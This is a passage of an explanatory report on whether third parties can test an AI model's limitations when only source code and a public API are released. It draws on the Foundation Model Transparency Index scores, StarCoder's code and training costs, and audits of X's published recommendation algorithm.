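# Whether third parties can evaluate a model's limitations when its source code and a public API are available

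## What does it mean to evaluate a model's limitations from outside?

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most models today are made by machine learning, in which developers let the program adjust itself to large amounts of data instead of writing the rules for answering. This makes models hard to predict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, observes that even developers often cannot anticipate the specific ways a model will fail, or show that it will not. People therefore learn about a model's weaknesses largely by testing it. The developer does some testing before release, and academics, journalists, public agencies and hobbyists do more afterwards, with whatever access the developer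 has given them.

Developers differ a great deal in how much access they give to their models. A developer might publish a model's source code, the human-readable programs that define, train, run or test it. The developer might also offer an application programming interface (API), through which anyone's program can send inputs to the model on the developer's servers and receive the outputs. Source code is only one part of a model, so outsiders with both kinds of access may still lack what they need to find its weaknesses for themselves.

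### What a model consists of

The usual notation for a neural network, the kind of program behind current general-purpose models, is

y = f(x; θ)

where x is the input, y is the output, f is a fixed recipe of calculations and θ (theta) is a list of numbers that the recipe uses. Kang, in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a set of lecture notes from Seoul National University, introduces networks in this way: the network defines the mapping from x to y, and training finds the value of θ. The numbers in θ are the model's weights. The source code supplies f.

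A toy example shows how much a model's output depends on its weights, θ. Let f(x; θ) = θ₁x + θ₂, which is one line of code. With θ = (2, 1), an input of 3 gives 7. With θ = (−1, 0), the same input gives −3. Someone who has the code but neither weight knows that the model draws a straight line, but not which one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook treatment, states more generally that for a fixed architecture (roughly, the number, size and wiring of the network's layers), every choice of weights defines a specific function. Real models have many more weights than this example. The largest version of StarCoder2, a mid-sized model for writing computer code, has 15 billion.

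Unlike code, which programmers write, the weights are also data, a very large file of numbers that no person wrote. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed scheme for classifying releases, recommends separate files and separate licences for the two. A developer can easily publish one without the other.

A language model's f produces a probability for each possible next word. A further step picks one, usually with some element of chance, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same question may therefore get different answers if it is asked twice.

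*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden instructions, filters and web search among the things that providers may add to a model when they offer it to the public. The model and these additions together form a hosted system, which can be better or worse at a task than the model alone. For example, a model that is poor at arithmetic looks much stronger with a calculator attached.

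### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below uses a later, seven-level scale from Bengio and colleagues. The examples are also theirs, from February 2026, except for Pythia in the last row, which *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) classes as fully open.

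| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Does the outsider hold θ? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | No | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | No | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from any program, in bulk | No | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for a specific need | No | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
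| Open-weight | Download, run, inspect and alter the model | Yes | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence | Yes | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | Yes | Pythia (EleutherAI) |

The upper end of the scale is blurry. Lozhkov and colleagues put BLOOM in the same class as Pythia, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because of its licence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a model family released in October 2026, describes open weights, open training and evaluation code, and public training data, which seems to fit the last row. But users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading the models, and Solaiman's definition of "fully open" rules out any conditions on access. These differences matter little to a tester,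 who can run the model on their own machine in each case.

The largest step is from an API to open weights, because outsiders then get the weights θ themselves. This step is also irreversible, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a model behind an API. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers first offered hosted access to a limited group in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later.

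A developer who publishes the training code and runs an API but keeps the weights private does not fit any row of the table, because training code appears only in rows where the weights are already public. Scales of this kind are cumulative. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), which has a similar table, states that each higher category meets all the requirements of the lower ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy for much the same reason, and argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on the exact combination of components. So the question to ask about any release is which individual components are public.

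People often say "the source code is available" when they mean that the weights are. Bengio and colleagues note that most models labeled "open source" are open-weight, and that Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with the code for running them but not the code for training them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reserves "open source" for the release of the whole production workflow, and uses "open-washing" for developers taking credit for openness without providing it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes the difference as one between a complete blueprint and a finished artifact. Formal definitions of open-source AI disagree on how much of the training data a developer must release.

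The two meanings of "source code" put a tester in very different positions. If the developer has published code in the literal sense, the tester has f without θ and can read how the calculation runs but cannot perform it, so every observation of the actual model has to come through the API. Most people cannot afford to train a substitute from the published code (leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues), and a new training run would normally produce a different θ anyway. If "source code" was instead used loosely to mean an open-weight release, then by Michaelov and colleagues' definition the developer has published the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The tester then has both f and θ, and hardly needs the API.

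*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an auditor's black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system's inner workings, including the weights and the ability to change them by further training. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as an API that also returns the probabilities behind each word. The paper adds a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including documentation, training data, internal test results and source code.

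*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code as part of white-box access, so a reader of an audit report cannot assume that "white-box" means the same thing from one author to the next. Casper and colleagues' classification fits y = f(x; θ) better, because a tester who has the code without the weights can learn how the model was built but cannot inspect the trained model. Under their classification, public code plus a public API amounts to black-box access with one piece of outside-the-box information.

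The two works are also closer on the value of black-box testing than they sound, and they can both be right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

### Limitations, capabilities and risks

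A limitation is something that a model cannot do, or does only some of the time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), a scorecard of what developers disclose, defines capabilities as the specific and distinctive functions that a model can perform, and limitations as those it cannot. One of its examples is a model that cannot answer questions about current events because its training data stop at a certain date. Another is a model that is "not very capable" in a specific application, which is a weaker condition than being unable to perform a function.

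A model's limitations can be divided into inabilities and unreliabilities. An inability is a task at which the model fails almost every time. For example, if a model cannot translate into Wolof, a language of Senegal, someone who asks it for a birthday message in Wolof will get text that no Wolof speaker can follow, however the request is worded. An unreliability is a task at which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A student who asks for five books on the French Revolution might get four real books and one that does not exist, though its title and author are plausible. Let p be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a question of a certain kind. Then p is close to 0 for an inability and somewhere between 0 and 1 for an unreliability, in which case a user needs to know its value.

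Risk is different from limitation. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so it depends on who uses the model and for what. The same garbled Wolof sentence is harmless on a birthday card but dangerous on a medicine label. Some risks involve no limitation and come from what a model does well, such as writing fluent fraudulent emails.

The line between limitations and risks is not entirely clear. Bommasani and colleagues classify hallucinations, meaning false information that a model presents as fact, as risks. Bengio and colleagues treat them as failures of reliability, and their examples include legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents. The second classification seems more useful for testing, because a tester can count invented citations without knowing whether any will be used in court.

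### Third parties, and three questions in one

Bommasani and colleagues take a third party to be an entity "significantly or fully independent" of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes third-party evaluation from first-party evaluation, which the developer does in-house, and second-party evaluation, which a contractor does for the developer. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audit policy, some people would call a paid consultant a third party, while others may think the payment disqualifies the consultant as an external overseer. The word "significantly" leaves room for this disagreement, but a contractor who needs the developer's consent before publishing a bad result is hard to call meaningfully independent.

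*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third parties for their freedom from commercial and contractual ties. It also notes that thousands of people are willing to evaluate models, far more than any developer employs or hires. *FLARE-AI* adds that third parties bring expertise and perspectives that a developer's staff may lack. For example, a company may well have no Wolof speaker on its testing team, although millions of people speak the language.

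To ask whether such people can evaluate a model's limitations is to ask about at least three things, which often come apart.

Whether third parties can evaluate a model depends partly on their having permission and the means. The California report lists both access to the model and the developer's permission as requirements, and an API whose terms of use forbid certain tests provides access without permission for those tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, adds legal protection for auditors and institutional legitimacy, and stresses how unevenly all of these are distributed. A university laboratory with lawyers and a research budget is in a better position than a lone researcher using the same API.

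Another question is whether anyone has run the tests and published the results. Outsiders may have both permission and the means to test a model, yet never do it. For example, an open-weight model can be available for download for years without anyone testing how well it handles Wolof.

Developers may also describe a model's shortcomings themselves, usually in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, training and performance. A developer can publish a candid list of faults for a model that no outsider can access, or give outsiders complete access without publishing such a list. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat the possibility of outside testing separately from the developer's description of limitations. *Apertus 1.5* provides both, with sections on known limitations and external evaluation alongside the weights, code and data.

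A developer who publishes a model's source code and opens a public API gives third parties some of the tools they need to evaluate its limitations. The terms of use determine whether they are allowed to do so. Neither step produces test results or obliges the developer to document the flaws it already knows about.

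## How has the question been scored, and what did the scores show?

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI companies on both access and documentation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people can build products on. The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about how each company built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. Each "yes" earns one point. Of the three editions (October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025), the first two include a point for whether third parties can evaluate the model's limitations.

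### Three points for limitations in 2023

In the 2023 edition, Bommasani and colleagues scored ten developers on what they had made public. Three of the 100 points were for limitations. A developer earned the description point by clearly describing more than one limitation, even if the list was incomplete. The demonstration point required illustrating several limitations with examples that a reader without technical expertise could follow. The evaluation point went to any developer whose model outsiders could test for limitations, whether or not anyone had done so.

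Bommasani and colleagues give an API and open weights as examples of what would earn the evaluation point, as long as nothing (such as a usage policy) restricts people from evaluating limitations. The examples are only illustrative and do not include source code, but code alone seems unlikely to qualify, since a tester without the weights has no trained model to run. A developer with public code and a public API would have earned the point for the API alone.

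The standard for limitations was lower than the one for capabilities and risks. For those two, a third party had to have carried out an evaluation, the results had to be public, and the developer's own materials had to refer to them. Three developers met that standard for capabilities and four for risks, while nine earned the evaluation point for limitations.

| Developer and model | Outside access | Limitations described | Limitations demonstrated | Open to outside evaluation |
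|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | Open weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | Open weights and data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | Open weights and data | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | API | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, PaLM 2 | API | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | API | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | API | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | API | No | No | Yes |
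| Amazon, Titan Text | API | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None (API planned) | Yes | No | No |
| Total | | 8 | 1 | 9 |

(The paper's summary of findings puts the number of developers that demonstrated limitations at two, but its score table and its detailed discussion both give only Cohere.)

Each of the ten developers has the same score in the last column as on another indicator, black-box access. In practice, the evaluation point depended on whether an outsider could query the model. No developer with an API lost the point over a restrictive usage policy. The three developers that had released their weights received the same score as the six that had only an API, although a tester can do far more with the weights.

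Three of the developers gave access to their models without documenting the models' limitations. AI21 Labs earned no point for describing Jurassic-2's limitations, but it referred to third-party evaluations of the model's capabilities and risks, so readers would have had to infer the limitations from those results. Amazon provided even less information about Titan Text. It described what the model could do, but it earned no points for evaluating those capabilities, for third-party evaluations or for describing limitations. Anyone with access to the API could still have tested the model.

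By contrast, Inflection described the limitations of Inflection-1 but had not yet released its API. People could talk to Pi, the company's chatbot, but Bommasani and colleagues recorded no outside access to the model itself, so readers had no good way to check Inflection's description.

Developers disclosed less about their models' limitations than about their capabilities, although the average scores were close, at 60% and 62% of the available points. Half of the 18 limitations points came from the evaluation indicator, which a developer could earn just by running an API. On description and demonstration alone, developers earned 9 of 20 points for limitations and 17 of 20 for capabilities. Most of that gap is in demonstration, where eight developers showed examples of their models' capabilities and only one showed examples of its model's limitations. Bommasani and colleagues worry that this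 kind of asymmetry inflates people's trust in the models. They also concede that some indicators, including the one for describing limitations, were very generous.

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether outsiders could evaluate mitigations, the changes that a developer makes to a model to reduce its risks. The same standard applied, so evaluation had to be possible even if nobody had done it. No developer earned that point. Outsiders can find some of a model's failures by querying it, but measuring a mitigation is harder. One obstacle is that it usually means comparing the model with a version that lacks the mitigation, which a single public API may not provide.

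### StarCoder in 2024

The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators, but the team now gathered evidence from reports that developers submitted themselves. Fourteen developers submitted reports, which could include information they had not disclosed before. The average score rose from 37 to 58. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the new information accounted for much of the increase.

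The published reports give each developer's evidence alongside the scorers' reasons. One of them, *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), covers StarCoder, a code-writing model and the predecessor of StarCoder2. StarCoder came from BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. BigCode had published the model's weights, training data and development code, and it also ran an online demo. StarCoder earned the points for description and evaluation but not the one for demonstration.

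For the description point, BigCode cited a section of its technical paper. The topics it named were data licensing, the process for programmers to opt out of the training data, the detection of personal information, malicious code, English-only evaluations, and tools for tracing generated code to its source. None of these is a programming task that StarCoder fails at. The scorers called the section extensive and noted that it covered the development process as well as the model. So a developer can earn this point with a long and candid list even if much of it isn't about what the model cannot do.

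For the point on demonstrating limitations, BigCode cited three appendices with examples of StarCoder in use. It had cited the same appendices, in nearly the same words, to demonstrate the model's capabilities. The scorers accepted them for capabilities but rejected them for limitations because the examples did not clearly show any limitations.

BigCode did show StarCoder failing, but as evidence for a separate point on demonstrating risks. One prompt asked for the US states from smallest to biggest, and StarCoder listed them in alphabetical order. In a second example, the model explained why men are more valuable than women. The scorers gave the point for risks, but the list of states shows an ordinary limitation, because the model got a simple task wrong. A score can depend on which point a developer submits its evidence for, although this one example would not have been enough for the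 limitations point, which required several.

For the evaluation point, BigCode wrote that StarCoder was available through Hugging Face's platform and that Hugging Face had tested it on 119 tasks for a public leaderboard. This is weak evidence of third-party testing, since Hugging Face helped to build the model, but the point required only that outsiders could run such tests. (Independent researchers had also tested StarCoder, and the scorers cited one of their benchmarks when they gave it the point for third-party evaluation of capabilities.) The scorers gave the limitations point because the weights were available without restrictions on evaluating limitations. They did not mention the public code or the demo. They cited the weights even for black-box access, for which BigCode had pointed to the demo.

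### EleutherAI's objections

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, criticized the first edition in a post titled *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). The writers disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the ten models scored, or belonged to institutions that had. By their count, BLOOMZ deserved 85 points instead of 53. Some of the difference came from facts they said the scorers had missed, such as who owned the training hardware, which the BLOOMZ paper states.

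Their complaint about weights is the most relevant to outside testing. They argue that without the weights and training data, outsiders have to take many of a developer's claims on trust. Yet releasing the weights earned one point for full access to the model, and access to the data earned two more, for a total of 3 points out of 100.

The index team replied that a developer who releases weights scores on six indicators, not one. These are full access, black-box access, the procedure for getting access, version numbering, a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned all of these except full access, even though OpenAI keeps its weights private. EleutherAI has the stronger argument. The published scores confirm its claim about GPT-4, and a developer can also earn the point for third-party evaluation of limitations as easily with an API as with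 open weights.

EleutherAI also objected that the index does not distinguish models from the hosted services built around them. Many indicators make sense only for a service, such as whether users can appeal when the company acts against them for breaking its rules. EleutherAI counted more than ten that could not apply to BLOOMZ. The index team answered that a developer could earn the points for the questions about user data by stating that it does not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might ask about. The distinction matters to testers because a test through an API is a test of the service.

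A smaller objection, from EleutherAI, is that description, demonstration and third-party evaluation of limitations are levels of a single question, so scoring them separately gives the subject extra weight. This may be fair for description and demonstration, since the only developer to demonstrate limitations had also described them. But third-party evaluation is not a higher level of the same question, because AI21 and Amazon earned that point without describing any limitations.

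The post also predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies hire staff to write documentation for every indicator and change nothing else.

### The 2025 edition

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and nine are unchanged. Nathan Lambert, one of the four writers of the EleutherAI critique, was among the outside reviewers of the new set. The paper now distinguishes openness, meaning public access to at least the weights, from transparency, meaning public access to information, but open weights are still worth one point.

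Wan and colleagues dropped the three limitations indicators and merged limitations, risks and trustworthiness under the heading of risks. The five indicators there measure whether the developer lists the risks it considered, reports an evaluation of them at release, publishes the code and prompts to repeat that evaluation, names the outside bodies that tested the model before release, and names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks. None measures whether an independent outsider can test the released model. The last covers contractors, whose work *FLARE-AI* would class as second-party evaluation. The indicator for black-box access is also gone, so a developer no longer earns a point just for offering a public API.

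The merger also means that a developer can score well without naming anything its model is bad at. For the point on risk evaluation, IBM reported seven scores for its Granite model, between 0.81 and 0.87, on categories such as violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. These scores are useful for judging harmful output, but a user can't tell from them whether Granite can translate a contract or add up a column of numbers.

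Other new or stricter indicators are more helpful to a tester, and few companies satisfied them. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies:

- Only IBM released code that lets third parties train and run its model.
- Twelve companies published results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. In 2023, when the scorers assumed that any standard benchmark was reproducible, five of ten developers had earned the equivalent point.
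- Only IBM did the same for its risk evaluations.
- No company disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which test questions also appear in the training data, which can make a model look better than it is.

Wan and colleagues also added an indicator on safe harbor, which a developer satisfies by disclosing its policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith. It is one of seven indicators on what happens after release. IBM satisfied all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI satisfied none.

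The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition had many new questions and covered a different set of companies, so the drop doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy, although Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that stopped disclosing some information. Comparisons within the 2025 edition are more reliable, and the most relevant one is among the five companies that released their flagship model's weights.

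| Developer and model | Total (of 100) | Risks, including limitations | After-release group, including safe harbor | Code to train and run | Reproducible capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 60% | 71% | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 20% | 0% | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 20% | 29% | No | No |
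| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0% | 0% | No | No |

IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, and the other three average 30. (A later passage of the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3, which do not fit the published totals.) Alibaba is the clearest case of access without documentation. Anyone can download and test Qwen 3, but Alibaba scored zero under the heading that now includes limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights private, each scored 60% there. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and has no open weights, came second overall with 72 points.

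The split among open developers may partly reflect how much effort they put into reporting, more than how candid they were. IBM and AI21 wrote their own reports for the index, while the index team compiled those for DeepSeek and Alibaba from public sources. On average, the reports compiled by the team scored about half as much as those written by companies. AI21 gained 19 points during the period when companies could respond to their draft scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the work companies put in, much as EleutherAI had predicted. But effort does not fully explain the split, because Meta also wrote its own report and scored only 31.

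The latest edition on the index's website is from December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues write there that openness is associated with transparency but does not guarantee it. The edition has no score for a developer that publishes its training code and runs a public API but keeps its weights private, because none of the eight companies with closed weights released their training code. IBM was the only company that did, and it had also released its weights.

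## What does released source code tell a tester?

Developers usually publish code in a repository, an online folder that anyone can read and copy. A model's repository can hold programs that prepare the training data, train the model, run it and test it. A tester who reads this code can find some limitations without sending the model any questions.

### Limitations that a reader can find in the code

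The code that defines and runs a model usually determines the longest input it can take, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. StarCoder's limit is about 8,000 tokens. According to Stanford CRFM's report on the model, it uses "learned absolute positional embeddings", a table with one row of learned numbers for each position in the input. Position 10,000 has no row, so the model can't read a 10,000-token file in one go, however the user words the request. The code also shows which media the model accepts. StarCoder has no component that turns images into numbers, so it can't read a screenshot. A tester can establish both limits without running the model. But the length limit is only an upper bound, and a model that accepts 8,000 tokens may still overlook something in the middle of them.

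The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list. A tester can run it on a laptop without the model. Common English words usually have their own tokens, while words in less common languages tend to be split into several. Many tokenizers break characters that aren't on the list into bytes. An Amharic letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so it may need three tokens. If an Amharic text needs four times as many tokens as its English translation, the model can process only a quarter as much text at once in Amharic as in English.

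Poor tokenizer coverage of a language also hints that the developer had little training text in it, but good coverage doesn't imply that the developer had a lot. Wolof speakers mostly use the Latin alphabet, so a tokenizer built for English will recognise nearly every letter of a Wolof sentence, even if the model can't write Wolof.

The data pipeline is the code that collects and filters the training data. Lozhkov and colleagues describe StarCoder2's pipeline in detail. Their main source was a snapshot of public code from 6 September 2023, so the model probably knows little about software that appeared later. Filters deleted files with more than 100,000 lines and, for nearly all languages, files in which letters made up less than a quarter of the characters. Volunteers also looked at about 1,000 file types and rejected 130, which removed 39 programming languages from the dataset. A tester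 could reasonably expect StarCoder2 to be weak in those languages.

Such expectations still need checking, because material a developer excludes from one source can enter through another. For example, Lozhkov and colleagues' comparison of their old and new datasets shows no Swift, Apple's programming language, in the old one, which supplied training data for the first StarCoder. But that model also trained on 54 gigabytes of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and some users may well have pasted Swift into their messages.

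A tester can see from the training code how the model was trained. StarCoder's training included "fill-in-the-middle", which rearranges some files so that the model learns to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides. If a model's training lacked that step, a tester could expect worse results on half-finished programs. StarCoder2 was first trained on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and on inputs of up to 16,000 only in a later stage, so a tester has reason to test it carefully on long files.

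Hand-coded rules, such as a filter that blocks certain words, are the easiest limitations to read in source code. But a provider may keep these rules in the hosted system, outside the published code.

### Why most limitations are not in the code

In the notation y = f(x; θ), where θ is the model's weights, released source code describes f or how θ was produced. Most of what a model can and can't do depends on the values in θ, which no one can learn by reading the code. When StarCoder's training began, its weights were random and it could do nothing useful. Less than a month later it could write working Python, although the code that ran it was essentially the same. In BigCode's own example, StarCoder listed the US states alphabetically when asked for them by size, but no line of the code instructs it to do that.

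Developers can fail to explain a model's weakness even when they have its code, training data and weights. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model performs worse for its size than the other two, and the team wrote that it did not know why. An outsider with only the code would have had no reason to predict this.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that two recommendation models that learn from the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two that learn from different data with the same algorithm. If this is also true of language models, which seems likely, the training data would tell a tester more than the training code does when a developer publishes only the code.

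### Could a tester recreate the weights?

A tester with the training code could in principle run it and produce new weights. StarCoder is a favourable case, because its training data are public too. The main cost is

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

where a GPU is the type of chip that does most of the work in training. According to Stanford CRFM, training StarCoderBase, the version before a final stage focused on Python, took 320,256 GPU-hours on 512 Nvidia A100 chips. That is about 626 hours per chip, or 26 days. The final stage added 3.5%, for a total of roughly 331,500 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary a lot, but at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour the whole run would cost about $663,000. At $1 it would cost half as much, and at $4 twice as much.

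This estimate covers one successful run and excludes staff, storage and failed attempts. A well-funded laboratory might manage such a run for a model like StarCoder, a 2023 model with 15.5 billion weights, but almost nobody could do so for a leading model.

The new run would also produce a different model. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A developer can publish the settings that fix both, but small differences tend to appear anyway, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow over many thousands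 of steps. Hardware and software also affect results after training, and Michaelov and colleagues call such details a substantial source of irreproducibility even when a model's weights are fixed.

A copy retrained from the released code would have the same input length limit as the original and probably a similar average score, but it might fail on different questions. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to study design choices, such as the effect of removing a filter, but a poor way to find out how often the original model gets a particular kind of question right. If the training data are private, the tester has to substitute other data, and the two models will probably differ more.

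### What evaluation code adds

Evaluation code is probably the most useful part of a repository for a tester who doesn't have the model's weights. It usually needs only the model's outputs, so the tester can often run the developer's tests through the public API and check whether the scores match the reported ones.

The code also shows which choices produced those scores, such as the exact wording of the questions and the number of attempts the model got. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is

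1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A developer who counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds can truthfully report 97% for a model that will give a wrong answer to most people who ask it once. Marking rules can also make scores too low. A program that accepts only the letter "B" will mark "The answer is B" as wrong, which makes the model look worse at the subject than it is.

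Reruns have overturned published results in research on recommendation algorithms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a study in which researchers managed to reproduce 12 neural-network methods from prestigious conferences and found that simple methods outperformed 11 of them. It also cites work by Hidasi and Czapp showing that results change materially depending on whose implementation of a comparison method a researcher uses.

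Evaluation code covers only the tests that the developer chose to write and publish. Someone who reruns all of BigCode's programming tests, for example, learns nothing about how well the model handles Wolof. The 2025 transparency index also showed that few companies release evaluation code.

### X's recommendation algorithm

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that selects posts for its users' "For You" feed. Like a language model, the system combines code with learned weights, though it ranks posts instead of answering questions. Elon Musk, the company's owner, wrote that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

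Narayanan explained that Twitter's release left out the models that predict whether a user will like or reply to a post, as well as the data for training them. The formula for weighing likes against replies was also missing from the code because the company adjusted it often and stored it elsewhere, though it published the formula separately. Readers could see that the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. But doubling a post's score doesn't necessarily double its readers, and Narayanan argued that only Twitter could know the real effect, if it had run the experiments.

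Reading the code settled at least one rumour. Early reports held that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, rejected this based on the relevant code. Many readers also drew attention to a label called "author_is_republican", but Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023) reported that the code did not show how the company used it.

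Bekavac and Mayer did a much more systematic reading of the roughly 615,000-line version that X published in September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source, setting aside any code the current product no longer used. They then sorted the components by how much a reader could learn about them.

| Class | What a reader can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
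| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | A filter removes posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score by default, but X may override this |
| Interface only | A request to an outside model, and the kind of answer it returns | The language model Grok labels posts as spam or violent |
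| Opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear |

The audit found 13 dead ends, places where the running code depends on something that X did not release. The most important ones concern ranking. A post's basic score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of some reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the importance that X gives it. The model that predicts the probabilities is not in the release, and every w in the published code has a default value of zero. With those defaults, every post would get a basic score of zero, so an outsider could not reproduce X's ranking of even two posts.

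Over time, it became harder to tell from the code how the ranking treated paid accounts. The 2023 code multiplied verified authors' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, and the code passed the author's verification status to the ranking model as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could tell that the ranking still used verification, but not whether it raised or lowered a post's score. Any advantage for paying users would now be in the model's weights, where a reader of the code can't see it.

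Bekavac and Mayer also found a label for each post's political inclination. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics. They found no released filter or ranking step that used it, but could not rule out that unreleased parts of X's system did. With partial code, it is easier to confirm that a mechanism exists than that it doesn't, and a tester who finds one still has to check that its code runs. The release contained 36 references to settings from older, disconnected code, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A tester who skipped this check could have reported those filters as current policy.

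In January 2026, X published the code for a rewritten system in which a model similar to Grok ranks the posts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) that auditing the algorithm from this release was "not really possible at all". X had left out the training data and, citing security, the weightings of likes and replies that it had disclosed in 2023. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the code, because it is enough if the model has learned from users' behaviour that anger keeps people on the platform.

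X's later releases addressed some of these complaints. In May, X (2026) added a small trained version of its ranking model, Phoenix, which outsiders can run. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that in August X published 10 to 15 times as much code as before, this time with the weightings. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

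According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X also reported that outside researchers had trained and run Phoenix before the August release. This is good evidence that the code works, but weaker evidence about X's actual feed, because the company uses a larger model than the small public one and keeps training it on new data.

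Researchers have learned more about the feed's effects by collecting its output. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American users who let a browser extension record their feeds. The algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' stated values, especially for Democrats. The researchers could not say why Democrats saw more of these posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the main cause was the model's prediction of replies, and that X had recently changed how it weighed them. Someone with the code and the weightings might have suspected that replies were the cause, but would have needed the recorded feeds to measure the effect.

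### Is a partial release open source?

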